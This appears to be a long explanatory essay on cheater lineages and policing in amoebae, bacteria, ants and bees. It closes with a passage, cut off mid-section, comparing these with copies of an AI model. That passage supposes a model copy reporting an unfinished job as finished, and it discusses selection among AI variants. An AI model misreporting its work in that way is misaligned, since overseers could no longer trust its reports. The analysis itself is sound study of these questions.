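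A general decline in spore-making could also lower a strain's share. The descendants would have had to make about 12% fewer spores per starving cell to account for the whole drop. When alone, they made about 3% fewer, which could be due to chance, and the plausible range extended to 10% fewer. So a decline in spore-making probably explains only part of the drop.

Mutations that delay development are harder to rule out. They would do no harm in lines that never fruit, and they could lower a strain's share in mixtures without reducing the number of spores it makes alone. If that is what happened, developing promptly must have benefited wild amoebae. It may have helped them compete within chimeras, or spores that form sooner may be safer from drought or predators. The experiment shows that natural selection had maintained something useful in mixtures, but not whether it did so because of conflict.

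*Wild Dictyostelium discoideum social amoebae show plastic responses* reports that amoebae in mixed-strain groups used their genes differently from those in clonal groups and may have developed slightly more slowly. The paper interprets these differences as adaptation to conflict, but poor coordination between strains could contribute.

### Evidence that does not depend on unequal shares

An unequal share of spores is not enough to show that a wild strain evolved to cheat. This objection doesn't apply to the evidence for selection within *Myxococcus* groups, which comes from repeated mutations in the same genes, or to obligate cheaters such as *fbxA*⁻, which depend on others to fruit. The *Pseudomonas* strains that use a molecule they don't make are also hard to explain by fast growth alone.

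Unrelated strains can also harm each other directly. When La Fortezza and Velicer mixed a laboratory strain of *Myxococcus* with each of three wild strains, the laboratory strain's spore production fell by at least 98%. Competition for food is very unlikely to have caused this, because the cells were already starving.

In the same experiment, populations descended from the laboratory strain went through repeated rounds of fruiting with a partner that the researchers replaced each time. Populations paired with the wild antagonists kept more of their ability to build fruiting bodies than those paired with cheaters or with a harmless cooperator. La Fortezza and Velicer conclude that fighting between strains can promote cooperation within them. But 16 of the 24 populations paired with antagonists died out, compared with one of the other 40. The survivors may therefore have looked more cooperative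 partly because populations that fruited poorly had already died out.

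## Worker reproduction and policing in insect colonies

Workers in many insect colonies stop one another from reproducing. Honeybee workers eat eggs that other workers have laid, and some ants attack nestmates whose ovaries have become active. Biologists call both behaviours policing. In most species, policing may well be evidence of conflict, because most insect colonies are families rather than clones. But some clonal ants also police, even though it should make no genetic difference which worker lays the eggs.

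### Sons, brothers and nephews

In ants, bees and wasps, females develop from fertilized eggs and have two sets of genes, while males develop from unfertilized eggs and so have no father and only one set. In most species workers can't mate, but many can lay unfertilized eggs. A worker's colony could therefore rear her own sons, her brothers (the queen's sons) or her nephews (the sons of other workers).

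A worker's relatedness to a male is the chance that he carries a copy of a given rare gene variant of hers. For her own son, the chance is 0.5. For a brother, it is 0.25, because there is a one in two chance that she got the variant from the queen and, if she did, a one in two chance that the queen also passed it to him.

Her relatedness to a nephew depends on *k*, the number of males that the queen mated with. Two workers have a 0.25 chance of sharing the variant through their mother. They can also share it through their father, who has only one set of genes and gives all of it to every daughter. If the queen's mates father equal numbers of workers, this adds 0.5/*k*, so workers are related to one another by 0.25 + 0.5/*k*. A sister passes on half her genes, so a worker's relatedness to her sister's son is

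0.125 + 0.25/*k*

| Queen's mates | Another worker | Own son | Brother | Nephew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

If the queen has mated once, a worker passes on more of her genes when the colony rears nephews than when it rears brothers. With two mates, there is no difference. With more than two, a worker does better if the colony rears brothers, so she gains by destroying other workers' eggs even if those eggs do the colony no harm. But she is still most closely related to her own sons, so every worker in such a colony gains both by laying eggs and by stopping the others from doing so.

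*Evolution of worker policing* (2016) credits this argument to Christopher Starr, who proposed it in 1984 without a model of how policing would evolve. Ratnieks and Wenseleers write in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* that a genetic model followed in 1988, and that a year later researchers found policing in the honeybee, whose queens mate with about ten males.

Workers can also have a reason to police that doesn't depend on relatedness. Egg-laying workers do less of the colony's work, they fight, and together they may lay more eggs than the colony can rear. If the queen has mated once, a worker gains 0.125 in relatedness each time a nephew replaces a brother. But she is related by 0.75 to a sister who becomes a new queen, so she loses overall if the colony loses more than one new queen for every six of these nephews. Even a modest loss of productivity can therefore favour policing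 where relatedness alone would oppose it.

### Two surveys of the same question

If relatedness matters most, workers' sons should be common in colonies whose queen mated once and rare in colonies whose queen mated with more than two males. If the costs to the colony matter most, the number of mates should make little difference.

Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, tested this with genetic data from 50 species of ants, bees and wasps. In 72% of the species, workers produced fewer than a tenth of the males. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to nephews than to brothers, but in 30 of these, workers still produced fewer than a tenth of the males.

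Related species often resemble each other because they inherited the same traits, so counting each one separately would exaggerate the evidence. Hammond and Keller therefore compared changes along the branches of the insects' family tree. They found no significant link between relatedness and the share of males that workers produced, and the slight trend was the opposite of what the relatedness argument predicts. Colony size made no clear difference either. Differences between colonies fitted the relatedness argument in one wasp species but contradicted it in four ant species. Hammond and Keller conclude that species differ mainly because of the harm worker reproduction does to the colony, though relatedness may also play a part.

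Relatedness favoured policing in at most seven of the 50 species in Hammond and Keller's survey. When they divided the species into two groups, by whether workers were more closely related to nephews or to brothers, the family tree gave them only three independent comparisons. They calculate that their main analysis had a better than 75% chance of detecting a large effect, but it could have missed a smaller one.

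Wenseleers and Ratnieks replied in 2006 with a larger survey. Their review reports that, across 90 species, workers' sons averaged 14% of males where workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, and 0.14% where they were more closely related to the queen's sons. In a set of 48 species, workers also policed more often where they were more closely related to the queen's sons. Both results held after the researchers accounted for the evolutionary relationships among the species. *Why do some queen bees eat their worker bee's eggs?* (2006), a press summary of the study, reports policing in every species whose queens mate with several males and in only 20% of species whose queens mate once, although it mixes up policing by workers with policing by queens.

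A hundredfold difference is strong evidence that relatedness matters, but much of Hammond and Keller's point still holds. An average of 14% means that queens produce most of the males even where workers would pass on more genes by raising nephews. Ratnieks and Wenseleers accept that relatedness leaves much unexplained, and that workers police in some species whose queens mate once, such as the European hornet. They suggest that policing in these species may force egg-layers back to work or help the colony raise more females. In some species the policing workers lay eggs themselves, so they also remove competitors to their own sons. Other researchers had proposed that honeybee workers simply remove eggs that are going to die. But honeybees leave dead eggs alone if the queen laid them, and workers' eggs usually develop well in colonies without a queen.

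Comparisons between closely related species also support both sides. *A Test of Worker Policing Theory in an Advanced Eusocial Wasp* reports that queens of the wasp *Vespula rufa* mate with few males and that workers produce a significant share of the males. In related wasps whose queens mate with more males, workers' sons are rare. The relatedness argument predicts this difference.

Moore and Liebig (2010), in *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*, found that in the ant *Camponotus floridanus*, workers in large colonies destroy eggs laid by other workers, while workers in newly founded colonies tolerate them. Relatedness can't explain this difference, because it stays the same as a colony grows. A worker that laid eggs in a tiny colony might harm it so much that she would be worse off herself, which would leave little for policing to prevent. The surface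 chemicals that policing workers use to tell eggs apart also change as the colony grows.

### Colonies without police

Policing affects how many workers try to lay as well as how many of their eggs survive. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate how many would lay if nobody interfered. An additional egg-layer replaces some of the other workers' sons with her own, but the colony loses her labour. In a large colony where egg-layers do no work, the two effects balance when the share of workers that lay is

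(1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*)

where *r* is the relatedness between workers. This gives 14% for colonies whose queen has one mate, 33% for two mates and 54% for ten.

In honeybee colonies with a queen, only 0.01 to 0.1% of workers lay eggs. Their relatedness of 0.3 is far too low to explain why so few do. In colonies that have lost their queen, policing stops and about 40% of workers lay eggs, which is much closer to the predicted 54%. The difference between colonies with and without a queen doesn't measure the effect of policing alone, because a colony that has lost its queen will also soon die and has only a last batch of males to rear.

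A comparison of the honeybee with nine wasp species supports the same conclusion. Fewer workers laid eggs in species whose colonies destroyed more of the workers' eggs. In colonies without a queen, workers laid less in species with higher relatedness, as Hamilton's rule predicts, because high relatedness makes workers more willing to forgo reproduction. The pattern reversed in colonies with a queen, because policing is stricter in species with low relatedness, and this outweighs the effect of relatedness on workers' willingness to forgo reproduction.

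Workers in some species also control which females become queens. Honeybee workers do this through food, and only about one female larva in 10,000 becomes a queen. In *Melipona* bees, future queens and workers grow in identical closed cells, so workers can't use food to control which larvae become queens. Up to 20% of the females become queens, which is about what theory predicts if larvae can choose their own caste and their mother has mated once. Nearly all of these queens are useless to the colony, and the workers kill them.

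If *r* is 1, as in a pure clone, the formula for egg-laying gives zero. An egg-layer would only replace her nestmates' offspring with genetically identical ones, and the colony would lose her labour. Selection should therefore favour no more laying than the colony needs, even without policing. The formula describes workers that lay male eggs in a queen's colony, but the reasoning for *r* = 1 also applies to ants that produce only daughters.

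### A clonal ant that attacks extra egg-layers

All workers of the Caribbean ant *Platythyrea punctata* can produce daughters from unfertilized eggs. This form of reproduction, called thelytoky, makes a colony clonal or nearly so. Usually only one ant in a colony lays eggs, although any worker could.

Hartmann, Wantia and colleagues (2003), in *Worker policing without genetic conflicts in a clonal ant*, found that workers attacked additional nestmates that began to reproduce, which kept the number of egg-layers low. At the time, biologists had good evidence of policing caused by genetic conflict but had not demonstrated policing for the sake of efficiency.

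The team changed the number of young in each colony to test whether policing benefited the colony, and concluded that it can make a colony more efficient. This makes sense if each additional egg-layer means more young to feed and one fewer worker to care for them. Ants in general also seem to care for their young poorly once the young outnumber the workers. Because the experiment did not vary the amount of policing, it measured the benefit indirectly.

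Hartmann, D'Ettorre and colleagues (2005), in *Fertility signaling*, investigated whether the waxy hydrocarbons on an ant's body trigger the attacks. These hydrocarbons vary with whether the ant is reproducing, so they could let workers find extra egg-layers without detecting any genetic difference.

Workers that police others by attacking them may also improve their own chances of replacing the egg-layer. In *Policing and dominance behaviour in the parthenogenetic ant Platythyrea punctata*, Brunner, Kellner and Heinze (2009) removed the old egg-layer from colonies and found that the workers that had policed most actively were the ones whose ovaries later became active.

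In a pure clone, a worker would gain no genetic advantage by fighting to become the egg-layer. Brunner and colleagues suggest that fighting might instead pick the most fertile worker as the next egg-layer, which would help the whole colony. Alternatively, the colonies may not be pure clones. *Platythyrea* occasionally reproduces sexually, the mother's genes can be reshuffled even in unfertilized eggs, and a colony may adopt workers from elsewhere. Any of these could create enough genetic difference between workers for selection to keep favoring fighting.

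Colonies can adopt outsiders. *Colony fusion causes within-colony variation in a parthenogenetic ant* reports that colonies from the Dominican Republic and Barbados readily merged in the laboratory and, once one of the two egg-layers was gone, became stable colonies containing more than one clone. In *Enforcement of Reproductive Synchrony via Policing in a Clonal Ant*, Teseo, Kronauer and colleagues (2013) report that colonies of the species they studied are often genetically mixed and that the more mixed ones police more.

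*Absence of Nepotism in Genetically Heterogeneous Colonies of a Clonal Ant* compared colonies of one clone with merged colonies of two. Workers were more aggressive in the merged colonies, but they did not mainly attack members of the other clone, which they might have done if they were fighting for their own. The results suggest that ants can perceive whether their colony is genetically uniform but can't reliably tell which nestmates are their closest kin.

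This is good evidence against favouritism towards clone-mates, but it doesn't rule out genetic conflict. Suppose a merged colony contains two clones in equal numbers and any worker might become the next egg-layer. A worker that takes over keeps out a member of the other clone about half the time, so she gains on average even if she can't tell the clones apart. Fighting that increases in mixed colonies and has no particular target is therefore what we would expect if workers were competing to reproduce.

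The attacks in single-clone colonies are harder to explain this way. They could still be a behavior that evolved because colonies sometimes merge, and that workers don't fully suppress when their own colony hasn't merged. Efficiency is the simpler explanation and has some experimental support, but studies of *Platythyrea* can't settle the matter because its history probably includes real genetic conflict.

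### Executions in the clonal raider ant

Few clonal ants provide a better test. *Non-nest mate discrimination and clonal colony structure in the parthenogenetic ant* (2013) notes that in the few asexual ants that biologists had studied well, colonies often contained a mix of clones, because workers drifted between colonies or colonies merged. Colonies of the clonal raider ant, whose workers alternate between laying eggs and tending larvae, come much closer to being single clones. *Behavioural individuality determines infection risk in clonal ant colonies* gives the average relatedness within these colonies as 0.996.

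In laboratory colonies, Teseo and colleagues saw workers drag a nestmate out of the nest, hold her down with her legs spread, and bite and sting her for hours or days. Many of the victims died. To find out which ants were attacked and why, the team watched 11 colonies of roughly 500 to 5,000 ants for 13 months and dissected many of the victims and attackers.

Ordinary raider ant workers have two ovarioles, the tubes in which eggs develop, but most of the victims had more. Of 201 victims, 92.5% had four to six, while 93.4% of 198 attackers had two. Workers with extra ovarioles are also larger and look partly like queens, according to *Static allometries of caste-associated traits vary with genotype but not environment*.

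Nestmates kill some ants that have extra ovarioles, but most escape. About one worker in 20 has extra ovarioles, and Teseo and colleagues estimate that nestmates attack only 0.09 to 0.9% of all workers. *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor* mentions that colonies in which at least half the workers have extra ovarioles occasionally occur and function.

The victims differed from other workers in when their ovaries were active. Of the 167 attacks for which the researchers knew the stage of the colony's cycle, about 85% took place while the colony was tending larvae, when workers normally stop laying. About 5% took place during the laying phase, and the rest came at the transition between the two. When other workers' ovaries had shrunk, the victims' were as developed as those of normal egg-layers in the laying phase. Most victims were about a month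 old, judging by the colour of their bodies, which darken with age. They had probably just been through their first laying phase and failed to stop laying.

When Teseo and colleagues took larvae away from small experimental colonies, the workers' ovaries developed, and the ants could lay within five to nine days. In colonies with larvae, ovaries stayed inactive. The victims of policing had active ovaries even though larvae were present, so they must have been less sensitive than other workers to whatever the larvae used to control them.

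### Were the victims cheaters?

A parasitic lineage might behave the same way, ignoring the larvae and adding its own eggs. Teseo and colleagues tested for one by comparing the DNA of victims, attackers and uninvolved ants. In eight colonies, all three groups were identical at six to eight highly variable places in the genome. Two other colonies contained two genotypes that differed by a single variant, but neither genotype was more common among the victims.

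The markers rule out an unrelated lineage, but they would almost certainly miss a new mutation in one gene. The frequency of attacks is better evidence against mutation. Between 900 and 9,000 workers per million are attacked, compared with 25 cheaters per million in the earlier example of a clone where mutation and selection balance. Teseo and colleagues consider it improbable that mutations arise so often, and think most victims differ from their nestmates in how their genes are used rather than in the genes themselves. Mutation could still account for a few victims, and a queen-like mutant of the species exists.

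They also point out that laying during the wrong phase would be a poor way to cheat, because the other workers easily detect and remove ants that do this. A cheater lineage would do better to lay more than its share during the normal laying phase, when the researchers saw few attacks and its eggs would be among many others.

If the victims are not genetic rivals, the colony probably kills them because they disrupt its schedule. Their eggs would hatch at the wrong time, and larvae of mixed ages would leave the colony without distinct periods for laying eggs and raising young. Teseo and colleagues argue that the colony would stop alternating between the two without policing. The hormone experiments described earlier, which broke the cycle, make this more plausible.

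It is less certain that the colony benefits from keeping the cycle. An ant that ignored the larvae could lay more often than once per cycle, so a colony of such ants might produce more eggs. If more workers survived as a result, these colonies should have replaced the ones with a cycle. They have not, so Teseo and colleagues infer that the cycle must be advantageous. This is reasonable, but they didn't compare the success of colonies with and without policing. The evidence from the raider ant is therefore strong on genetics and weaker on efficiency, while the reverse is true for *Platythyrea*.

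The raider ant descends from ants that reproduced sexually, and Teseo and colleagues can't rule out that policing first evolved in those ancestors in response to genetic conflict. They think policing's main function now is to keep the colony efficient, and they compare it to the way the immune system kills cancer cells. In both cases, members of a group destroy others that no longer respond to signals that limit reproduction.

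### The signal that triggers an attack

The victims' mixture of surface hydrocarbons, which gives an ant its smell, differed from that of their attackers and from that of other workers with extra ovarioles, whether those workers came from the laying phase or the brood-tending phase. Healthy workers with extra ovarioles smelled much the same in both phases. Active ovaries alone therefore did not explain the victims' smell, and Teseo and colleagues suspected that it marked them as abnormal.

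They then tested whether active ovaries alone would provoke an attack. They put fertile ants into colonies that were tending larvae. The fertile ants behaved differently from the sterile workers around them, but none of the workers attacked them. The foragers, which usually carry out the attacks, could tell whether a newcomer was the type with extra ovarioles but not whether she was ready to lay.

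This suggests that raider ants attack workers that don't respond properly to the colony's signals, rather than every worker able to lay at the wrong time. Sparing a healthy newcomer probably does the colony little harm, because the larvae would soon shut down her ovaries, whereas an ant that doesn't respond to larvae would go on laying. The experiment doesn't prove that smell triggers the attacks, since nobody gave a healthy ant a victim's smell to see whether her nestmates would attack her.

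### When policing does point to conflict

Honeybees and raider ants both suppress reproduction by force, but the individuals they suppress have different genetic interests. A honeybee worker whose egg escapes policing gains a son that carries more of her genes than a brother would. A normal raider ant whose eggs escape gains daughters with the same genes as everyone else's, and she loses along with the rest if the colony does badly. Policing alone is therefore not evidence that a group's members have divided interests.

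Attempts to escape policing are better evidence of conflict. Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe honeybee workers whose eggs survive policing, possibly because they smell like the queen's. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill their mother, who would otherwise eat their eggs. In a clonal colony, selection could favor such tactics only in a new mutant or a lineage from outside.

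## Cheater lineages in asexual ants and honeybees

The Japanese ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus* has a cheater lineage that began as a variant within the species and now enters colonies from outside. The species has no queens. Normal workers lay unfertilized eggs that become daughters. They lay mostly while young and do more of the colony's other work as they age. The cheaters lay more eggs than normal workers and do very little other work.

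### Telling a cheater from a queen

Wenseleers and Van Oystaeyen report in *Unusual modes of reproduction in social insects* that about half of all *Pristomyrmex* colonies contain some unusually large ants. These ants have extra ovarioles and traces of wings, and some have the small additional eyes found in queens of related species. If they had the same genes as their nestmates, they might be the colony's specialized egg-layers, much like queens, rather than cheaters.

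Shigeto Dobata, Kazuki Tsuji and their co-workers therefore compared the DNA of large and normal ants at four variable places. They found 30 combinations of variants, and the two kinds of ant differed greatly in which combinations they had. One combination occurred only in large ants, in samples from 2001 to 2008. It appeared in several colonies whose other members had different genotypes, which suggests that its carriers move between colonies. The researchers concluded that these ants are a separate lineage of cheaters. The large and normal ants of this population are more closely related to each other than to normal ants from another population, so the lineage arose within the species.

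Some large ants come from outside this lineage. Some genotypes that usually produce normal workers can also produce large ants, probably when the larvae get more food. The cheater lineage may therefore have started with a genetic change that made an existing response to food much easier to trigger.

Dobata and Tsuji later tested how the two types affect each other. Ryukyu Shimpo's *Researchers find that ants that do not work live longer* (2013) reports that workers living with cheaters did the cheaters' share of the work as well as their own, and died sooner. The cheaters produced more offspring than the workers, and those offspring did not work either. Groups of only cheaters produced no offspring, so these ants are obligate cheaters, like the *fbxA*⁻ amoebae that cannot fruit alone. In the field, too, normal ants reproduce less in colonies with a larger share of large ants.

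### How the lineage outlives its colonies

Dobata, Sasaki and colleagues (2011), in *Persistence of the single lineage of transmissible 'social cancer'*, estimate from the population's genetics that this lineage has lasted for 200 to 9,200 generations, even though it ruins the colonies it lives in. The range is wide, but even 200 generations is far longer than a cheater confined to a single failing colony would be expected to survive.

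The cheater lineage has lasted because it spreads. Suppose that each colony with cheaters passes them on to *R* other colonies, on average, before it dies. A lineage that never spreads has an *R* of 0 and dies with its colony. If *R* is at least 1, the lineage can persist even if it eventually kills every colony it enters, as an infection can persist even if it kills every patient. Spreading also gets around the protection of a single-cell bottleneck, because a cheater that moves to another colony finds new cooperators to exploit.

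However, cheaters have difficulty getting into other colonies. Nakamura and Dobata (2025), in *Discrimination against non-nestmates functions to exclude socially parasitic conspecifics*, put single cheaters or workers into other colonies. Workers in the host colonies attacked most of the cheaters, as they would any stranger, and only 6.7% of them got in. *Colony introduction assays to study nestmate discrimination of the ant Pristomyrmex punctatus*, which contains the data from these tests, describes how the researchers marked each intruder with paint, filmed her first encounters and checked on her after one hour and after 24 hours. The cheaters showed no special behaviour for getting past the workers. Nakamura and Dobata suggest that the lineage may be too young to have evolved any.

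At a success rate of 6.7%, a colony would have to send out about 15 cheaters for one to get into another colony. That may be enough, because a single cheater can found a new population by cloning herself. Cheaters may also get in more easily when colonies merge, a process that *Colony Fusion in a Parthenogenetic Ant, Pristomyrmex punctatus* examines in this species. Any cheaters in one merging colony would gain access to the other's workers. Workers might also come to accept an intruder that survives their first attacks, since Rockefeller University's *How ants distinguish friend from foe* reports that adult ants can learn to tolerate foreigners after repeated exposure.

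If cheaters spread too easily, they could destroy every colony in the population and die out themselves. Dobata and colleagues think limited travel prevents this, because cheaters may wipe out the colonies in one area while colonies elsewhere survive. They found that ants living farther apart were genetically more different, as expected if ants seldom move far. Cheaters and non-cheaters have lived in the same population for at least 25 years, so the cheaters have not caused a rapid collapse.

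### Miniature queens in a clone of workers

Biologists found a parasite of this kind in the clonal raider ant, much closer to its origin. Quanta Magazine's *A Mutation Turned Ants Into Parasites in One Generation* reports that Daniel Kronauer noticed two strange ants in a colony he collected in Okinawa in 2008. They were as small as workers but had wing buds, although the species has no queens. Similar ants later appeared in a laboratory colony, and Trible, Chandra and colleagues (2023) studied them in *A caste differentiation mutant elucidates the evolution of socially parasitic ants*.

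The team first swapped eggs between the winged ants and normal workers. All the eggs developed into the type that laid them, regardless of which type raised them. The difference was therefore inherited, even though the winged ants matched the rest of their clone at the usual DNA markers.

The mutants had larger eyes and more ovarioles than normal workers but were only 4.2% longer. In two related species that still have queens, queens are about 16% and 22% longer than workers. Queen-like features on a worker-sized body are typical of parasitic ant species that have no workers and live in other ants' colonies. The *Pristomyrmex* cheaters, by contrast, are large. The few that stay small look like ordinary workers, so their mutation seems to affect size, which in turn determines whether they develop queen-like features.

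Trible and colleagues then measured how the raider ant mutants lived.

| Measurement | Normal ants | Queen-like mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs per ant per day | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Ants taking part in each raid, in colonies of 16 ants of one type | 8.75 | 3.87 |
| Raids started in eight half-and-half colonies | 54 | 12 |
| Pupae surviving to adulthood, mutants at most 10% of pupae | 98.5% | 100% |
| Pupae surviving to adulthood, mutants more than half of pupae | 98.5% | About 50% |

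The mutants laid more than twice as many eggs and took less part in the raids the colony depends on for food. But when the two types grew up together in equal numbers, fewer mutant larvae survived to become pupae. Many mutants later died while trying to shed the pupal skin, perhaps because their wings got in the way. This was a problem only when mutants were common, so the workers may be able to help a few of them but not many.

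In colonies where the mutants were a minority, these gains and losses roughly balanced, and the mutants' share of the young was not significantly different from their share of the colony. The mutants contribute less than normal workers do, but a cheater must also leave more descendants in a mixed colony, and nobody has shown that the mutants do.

Trible and colleagues consider the mutants unable to survive without normal workers, which the experiments make likely but do not prove. Mutant-only colonies raided about as often as normal colonies, though with fewer ants, and mutant adults raised normal larvae nearly as well as workers did. If half of the mutants' pupae died and nothing else differed, the mutants would still produce about 0.22 young per ant per day, slightly more than the normal 0.19. Their dependence must therefore come mostly from weaker foraging, or from even more pupae dying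 without workers to care for them. Both would probably matter more in the wild than in the laboratory.

### A parasite without a new gene

To find the cause, the team sequenced two mutants and 15 normal ants from the same clone. Of the 168,819 DNA letters that varied, only 400 consistently differed between mutants and normal ants, and 364 of these were on chromosome 13. At all 364, normal ants had different letters on their two copies of the chromosome, while mutants had the same letter on both. In a stretch of 2.25 million letters containing 186 genes, the mutants had lost one version of the DNA and carried two copies of the other. The total amount of DNA had not changed, and the stretch contained no new mutations.

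Such a loss can happen when an ant makes an unfertilized egg. The developing egg cell duplicates its chromosomes, and the two versions of a chromosome may swap segments. The cell then divides the chromosomes into single sets, and two of these sets join to restore the double number. Normally the two sets carry different versions, so the daughter has the same genes as her mother. But after a swap, both sets may carry the same version of a segment, and the daughter loses the other version.

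Trible and colleagues propose that normal raider ants have one version of a stretch of DNA that allows an ant to develop as a worker, *W*, and one that makes her queen-like, *w*. *W* hides the effect of *w* in these *Ww* ants, but an ant that loses *W* becomes *ww* and develops into a miniature queen. A child can similarly inherit a genetic disease from two healthy carriers, though the ant has only one parent.

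The parasitic version probably evolved before the clone did. Chromosome 13 has features of a supergene, a group of neighbouring genes that offspring inherit together. One such feature is a long inverted stretch, which prevents the two versions from swapping segments. Michel Chapuisat, who studies ant supergenes, told Quanta Magazine that the parasitic version probably evolved over a long time in an ancestor that reproduced sexually. Ants with two copies would have been parasites, and the others would have been their hosts. When a *Ww* ant gave rise to an asexual line, all her descendants inherited the parasitic version without showing its effects.

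The mutation was also very recent. Apart from the large loss on chromosome 13, the mutants had nine new single-letter mutations. Trible and colleagues expect about 1.6 per generation, which suggests that the mutants arose about six generations earlier. If the two ants from Okinawa were mutants of the same kind, the change has probably happened more than once. During those six generations, the mutant line also lost variation in 19 smaller stretches of DNA, about twice the number of new single-letter mutations. Each loss can reveal previously hidden effects of a gene version, so members of a clone can come to differ faster than a count of new mutations would suggest.

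The evidence for the cause is strong but not conclusive. Researchers can't cross clonal ants to see which piece of DNA is inherited with the trait, and Trible and colleagues could not rule out 28 small genetic changes elsewhere in the genome as the cause. The lost stretch is still the best candidate, partly because it contains 24 of the species' 27 *CYP9* genes, which may help control moulting hormones. *Social parasite polymorphism*, a summary of follow-up research, reports evidence that the loss produces the queen-like form by changing a developmental hormone pathway.

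The finding challenges E. O. Wilson's 1971 theory that ants without workers must descend from part-time parasites that could still live alone. Wilson thought a new parasite would need to separate from its host before it could become a distinct species. The raider ant mutants show that this part-time stage isn't always necessary. Christian Rabeling, who studies parasitic ants, told Quanta Magazine that there are probably several routes to parasitism, including hybridization between species.

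### The Cape honeybee

Workers of the Cape honeybee, a South African subspecies, can clone themselves. They have much more to gain from laying eggs than other honeybee workers do, because a worker's daughter may become the colony's next queen and carry all of her mother's genes. *Worker thelytoky allows requeening of orphaned colonies* (Doums, Federici and colleagues, 2018) cites studies in which Cape workers produced up to 60% of the new queens in colonies that still had a queen. Workers that had entered other colonies produced 6 to 62% of the new queens there.

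Cape workers also have little genetic reason to stop one another from laying. A worker's cloned daughter has the same genes as her mother, so other workers are as closely related to her as they are to the queen's daughters. As expected, Wenseleers and Van Oystaeyen report that policing is weak in Cape bees.

One lineage of Cape workers has become a full-time parasite of a neighbouring subspecies, the African honeybee. Nobody has ever found a queen in this lineage. According to *Cancer*, a paper on the ecology of tumours, the clone has been invading African honeybee colonies since 1990. The invaders lay eggs, and their hosts raise the young, which also become parasites. The parasites do no work, so the colony eventually dies.

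Wenseleers and Van Oystaeyen describe several traits that suit the lineage to this life. Its workers are especially likely to drift into other colonies, and their ovaries become active even when a queen is present. Their chromosomes also swap segments less often than usual when the workers make eggs, which allows the lineage to keep two different versions of the single gene that determines a honeybee's sex and go on producing daughters. A bee with two different versions becomes female, but a bee with two copies of the same version becomes a male that does not survive. The kind of loss that produced the queen-like raider ants would therefore kill a Cape bee's offspring if it affected this gene.

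Parasitic lineages have evolved among both ants and bees that clone themselves, and Wenseleers and Van Oystaeyen suggest that competition among relatives explains this. A worker that lays eggs in her own colony competes mainly with her relatives, whereas in another colony she competes with strangers, so selection may favour workers that leave.

The ability to clone does not always lead to a parasitic lineage, though. Doums and colleagues studied the ant *Cataglyphis cursor*, whose workers can also produce daughters without mating. They kept pairs of colonies, one with a queen and one without, in outdoor enclosures for almost three months. Workers occasionally reproduced in the neighbouring colony. In one enclosure, three of the ten young queens in the colony with a queen were daughters of workers from the queenless one. But such cases were rare, and the researchers think the gains were too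 small to explain why workers can clone themselves.

### An ant with only queens

The rare Japanese ant *Temnothorax kinomurai* may show where this kind of evolution can lead. Every ant in the species is a queen, as Hamaguchi, Kinomura and colleagues (2026) report in *A parasitic, parthenogenetic ant with only queens and without workers or males*. According to Live Science's *Every ant is a queen in this parasitic species*, a young queen enters a colony of a related species, *Temnothorax makora*, and stings the colony's queen and the workers that resist most fiercely. If she succeeds, the remaining workers raise her cloned daughters.

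The team raised 43 offspring from six colonies, and all were queens. The researchers then gave these young queens new host colonies. Seven succeeded in taking one over, and they produced another 57 queens. The original 43 therefore left an average of about 1.3 daughters, which would be enough to sustain the species even though most takeovers failed. In nature, a young queen would also have to survive the search for a host.

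These results don't show that *T. kinomurai* began as a cheater in a clonal colony. Kronauer suggests that parasitism may instead have made asexual reproduction more advantageous. Sexual reproduction gives an ant colony genetically varied workers, which can help it resist disease and divide its work. A species without workers loses that benefit, so its queens gain less from mating.

### What holds each lineage back

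| Lineage | How it arose | Has it left its native colony? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pristomyrmex* cheaters | Probably a genetic change that made queen-like growth more likely | Yes, it lives in several colonies of its own species | Workers attack intruders, and the ants seldom travel far |
| Queen-like raider ants | Probably the loss of one version of part of a chromosome | No known spread | Many die as they become adults when they are common |
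| Parasitic Cape honeybees | One lineage of workers that could already clone themselves | Yes, it lives in colonies of another subspecies | It kills its hosts and must keep finding new ones |
| *T. kinomurai* | Unknown | Yes, each new queen needs a colony of another species | Most takeovers fail |

The ant *Platythyrea punctata* may have a different kind of protection, because usually only one worker in a colony lays eggs. Wenseleers and Van Oystaeyen compare this to a single-cell bottleneck, since a mutant egg-layer would gradually fill the colony with her own offspring. *Pristomyrmex* colonies have many egg-layers and so rely more on keeping strangers out.

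Attacking strangers does not protect the colony where a cheater first appears, because the cheater is already a nestmate. In Trible and colleagues' experiments, normal raider ants were not aggressive towards the queen-like mutants, although Teseo and colleagues saw workers of the same species kill nestmates that laid eggs at the wrong time. Looking like a queen and doing less work apparently did not provoke such attacks.

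## Where the comparison with copies of an AI model holds and where it fails

A biological cheater spreads if it meets three conditions: it differs from its groupmates in a way that its descendants inherit, it gains something at its groupmates' expense, and the more it gains, the more copies it leaves. The queen-like raider ants meet the first condition, but nobody has shown that they meet the last.

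Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: variants differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Copying need not be exact, so selection also continues when a company imitates a rival's successful design. Cheating also requires exploiting others, so a model that spreads because it writes better code can meet Lewontin's conditions without cheating.

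Whether instances of one model can meet the conditions for cheating depends on how people run and train them. The answers below cover four arrangements and are inferences from the biology, not experimental results.

### Copies that pass nothing on

Suppose a company runs 10,000 exact copies of a model and deletes each copy's context, the text it is working from, when its job is done. A copy may still do less than its share, perhaps because an ambiguous instruction leads it to report an unfinished job as finished. But the lapse ends when the context is deleted, so if 1% of jobs cause such lapses, about 100 copies will lapse in the thousandth batch, the same as in the first.

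Copying errors also matter far less for AI models than for cells. As Hendrycks notes, an AI could copy itself perfectly. Engineers can check each copy by comparing checksums, short numbers that a program calculates from the whole file. A 256-bit checksum would miss about one random error in 10<sup>77</sup>. By comparison, amoebae lost the ability to fruit at most about once in 30,000 divisions.

If the weights already contain a flaw, every copy has it. Like the cells of a colony that grew from a single mutant, the copies have no unflawed members to exploit. They may all fail together, but not because of cheating.

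### Memories that spread

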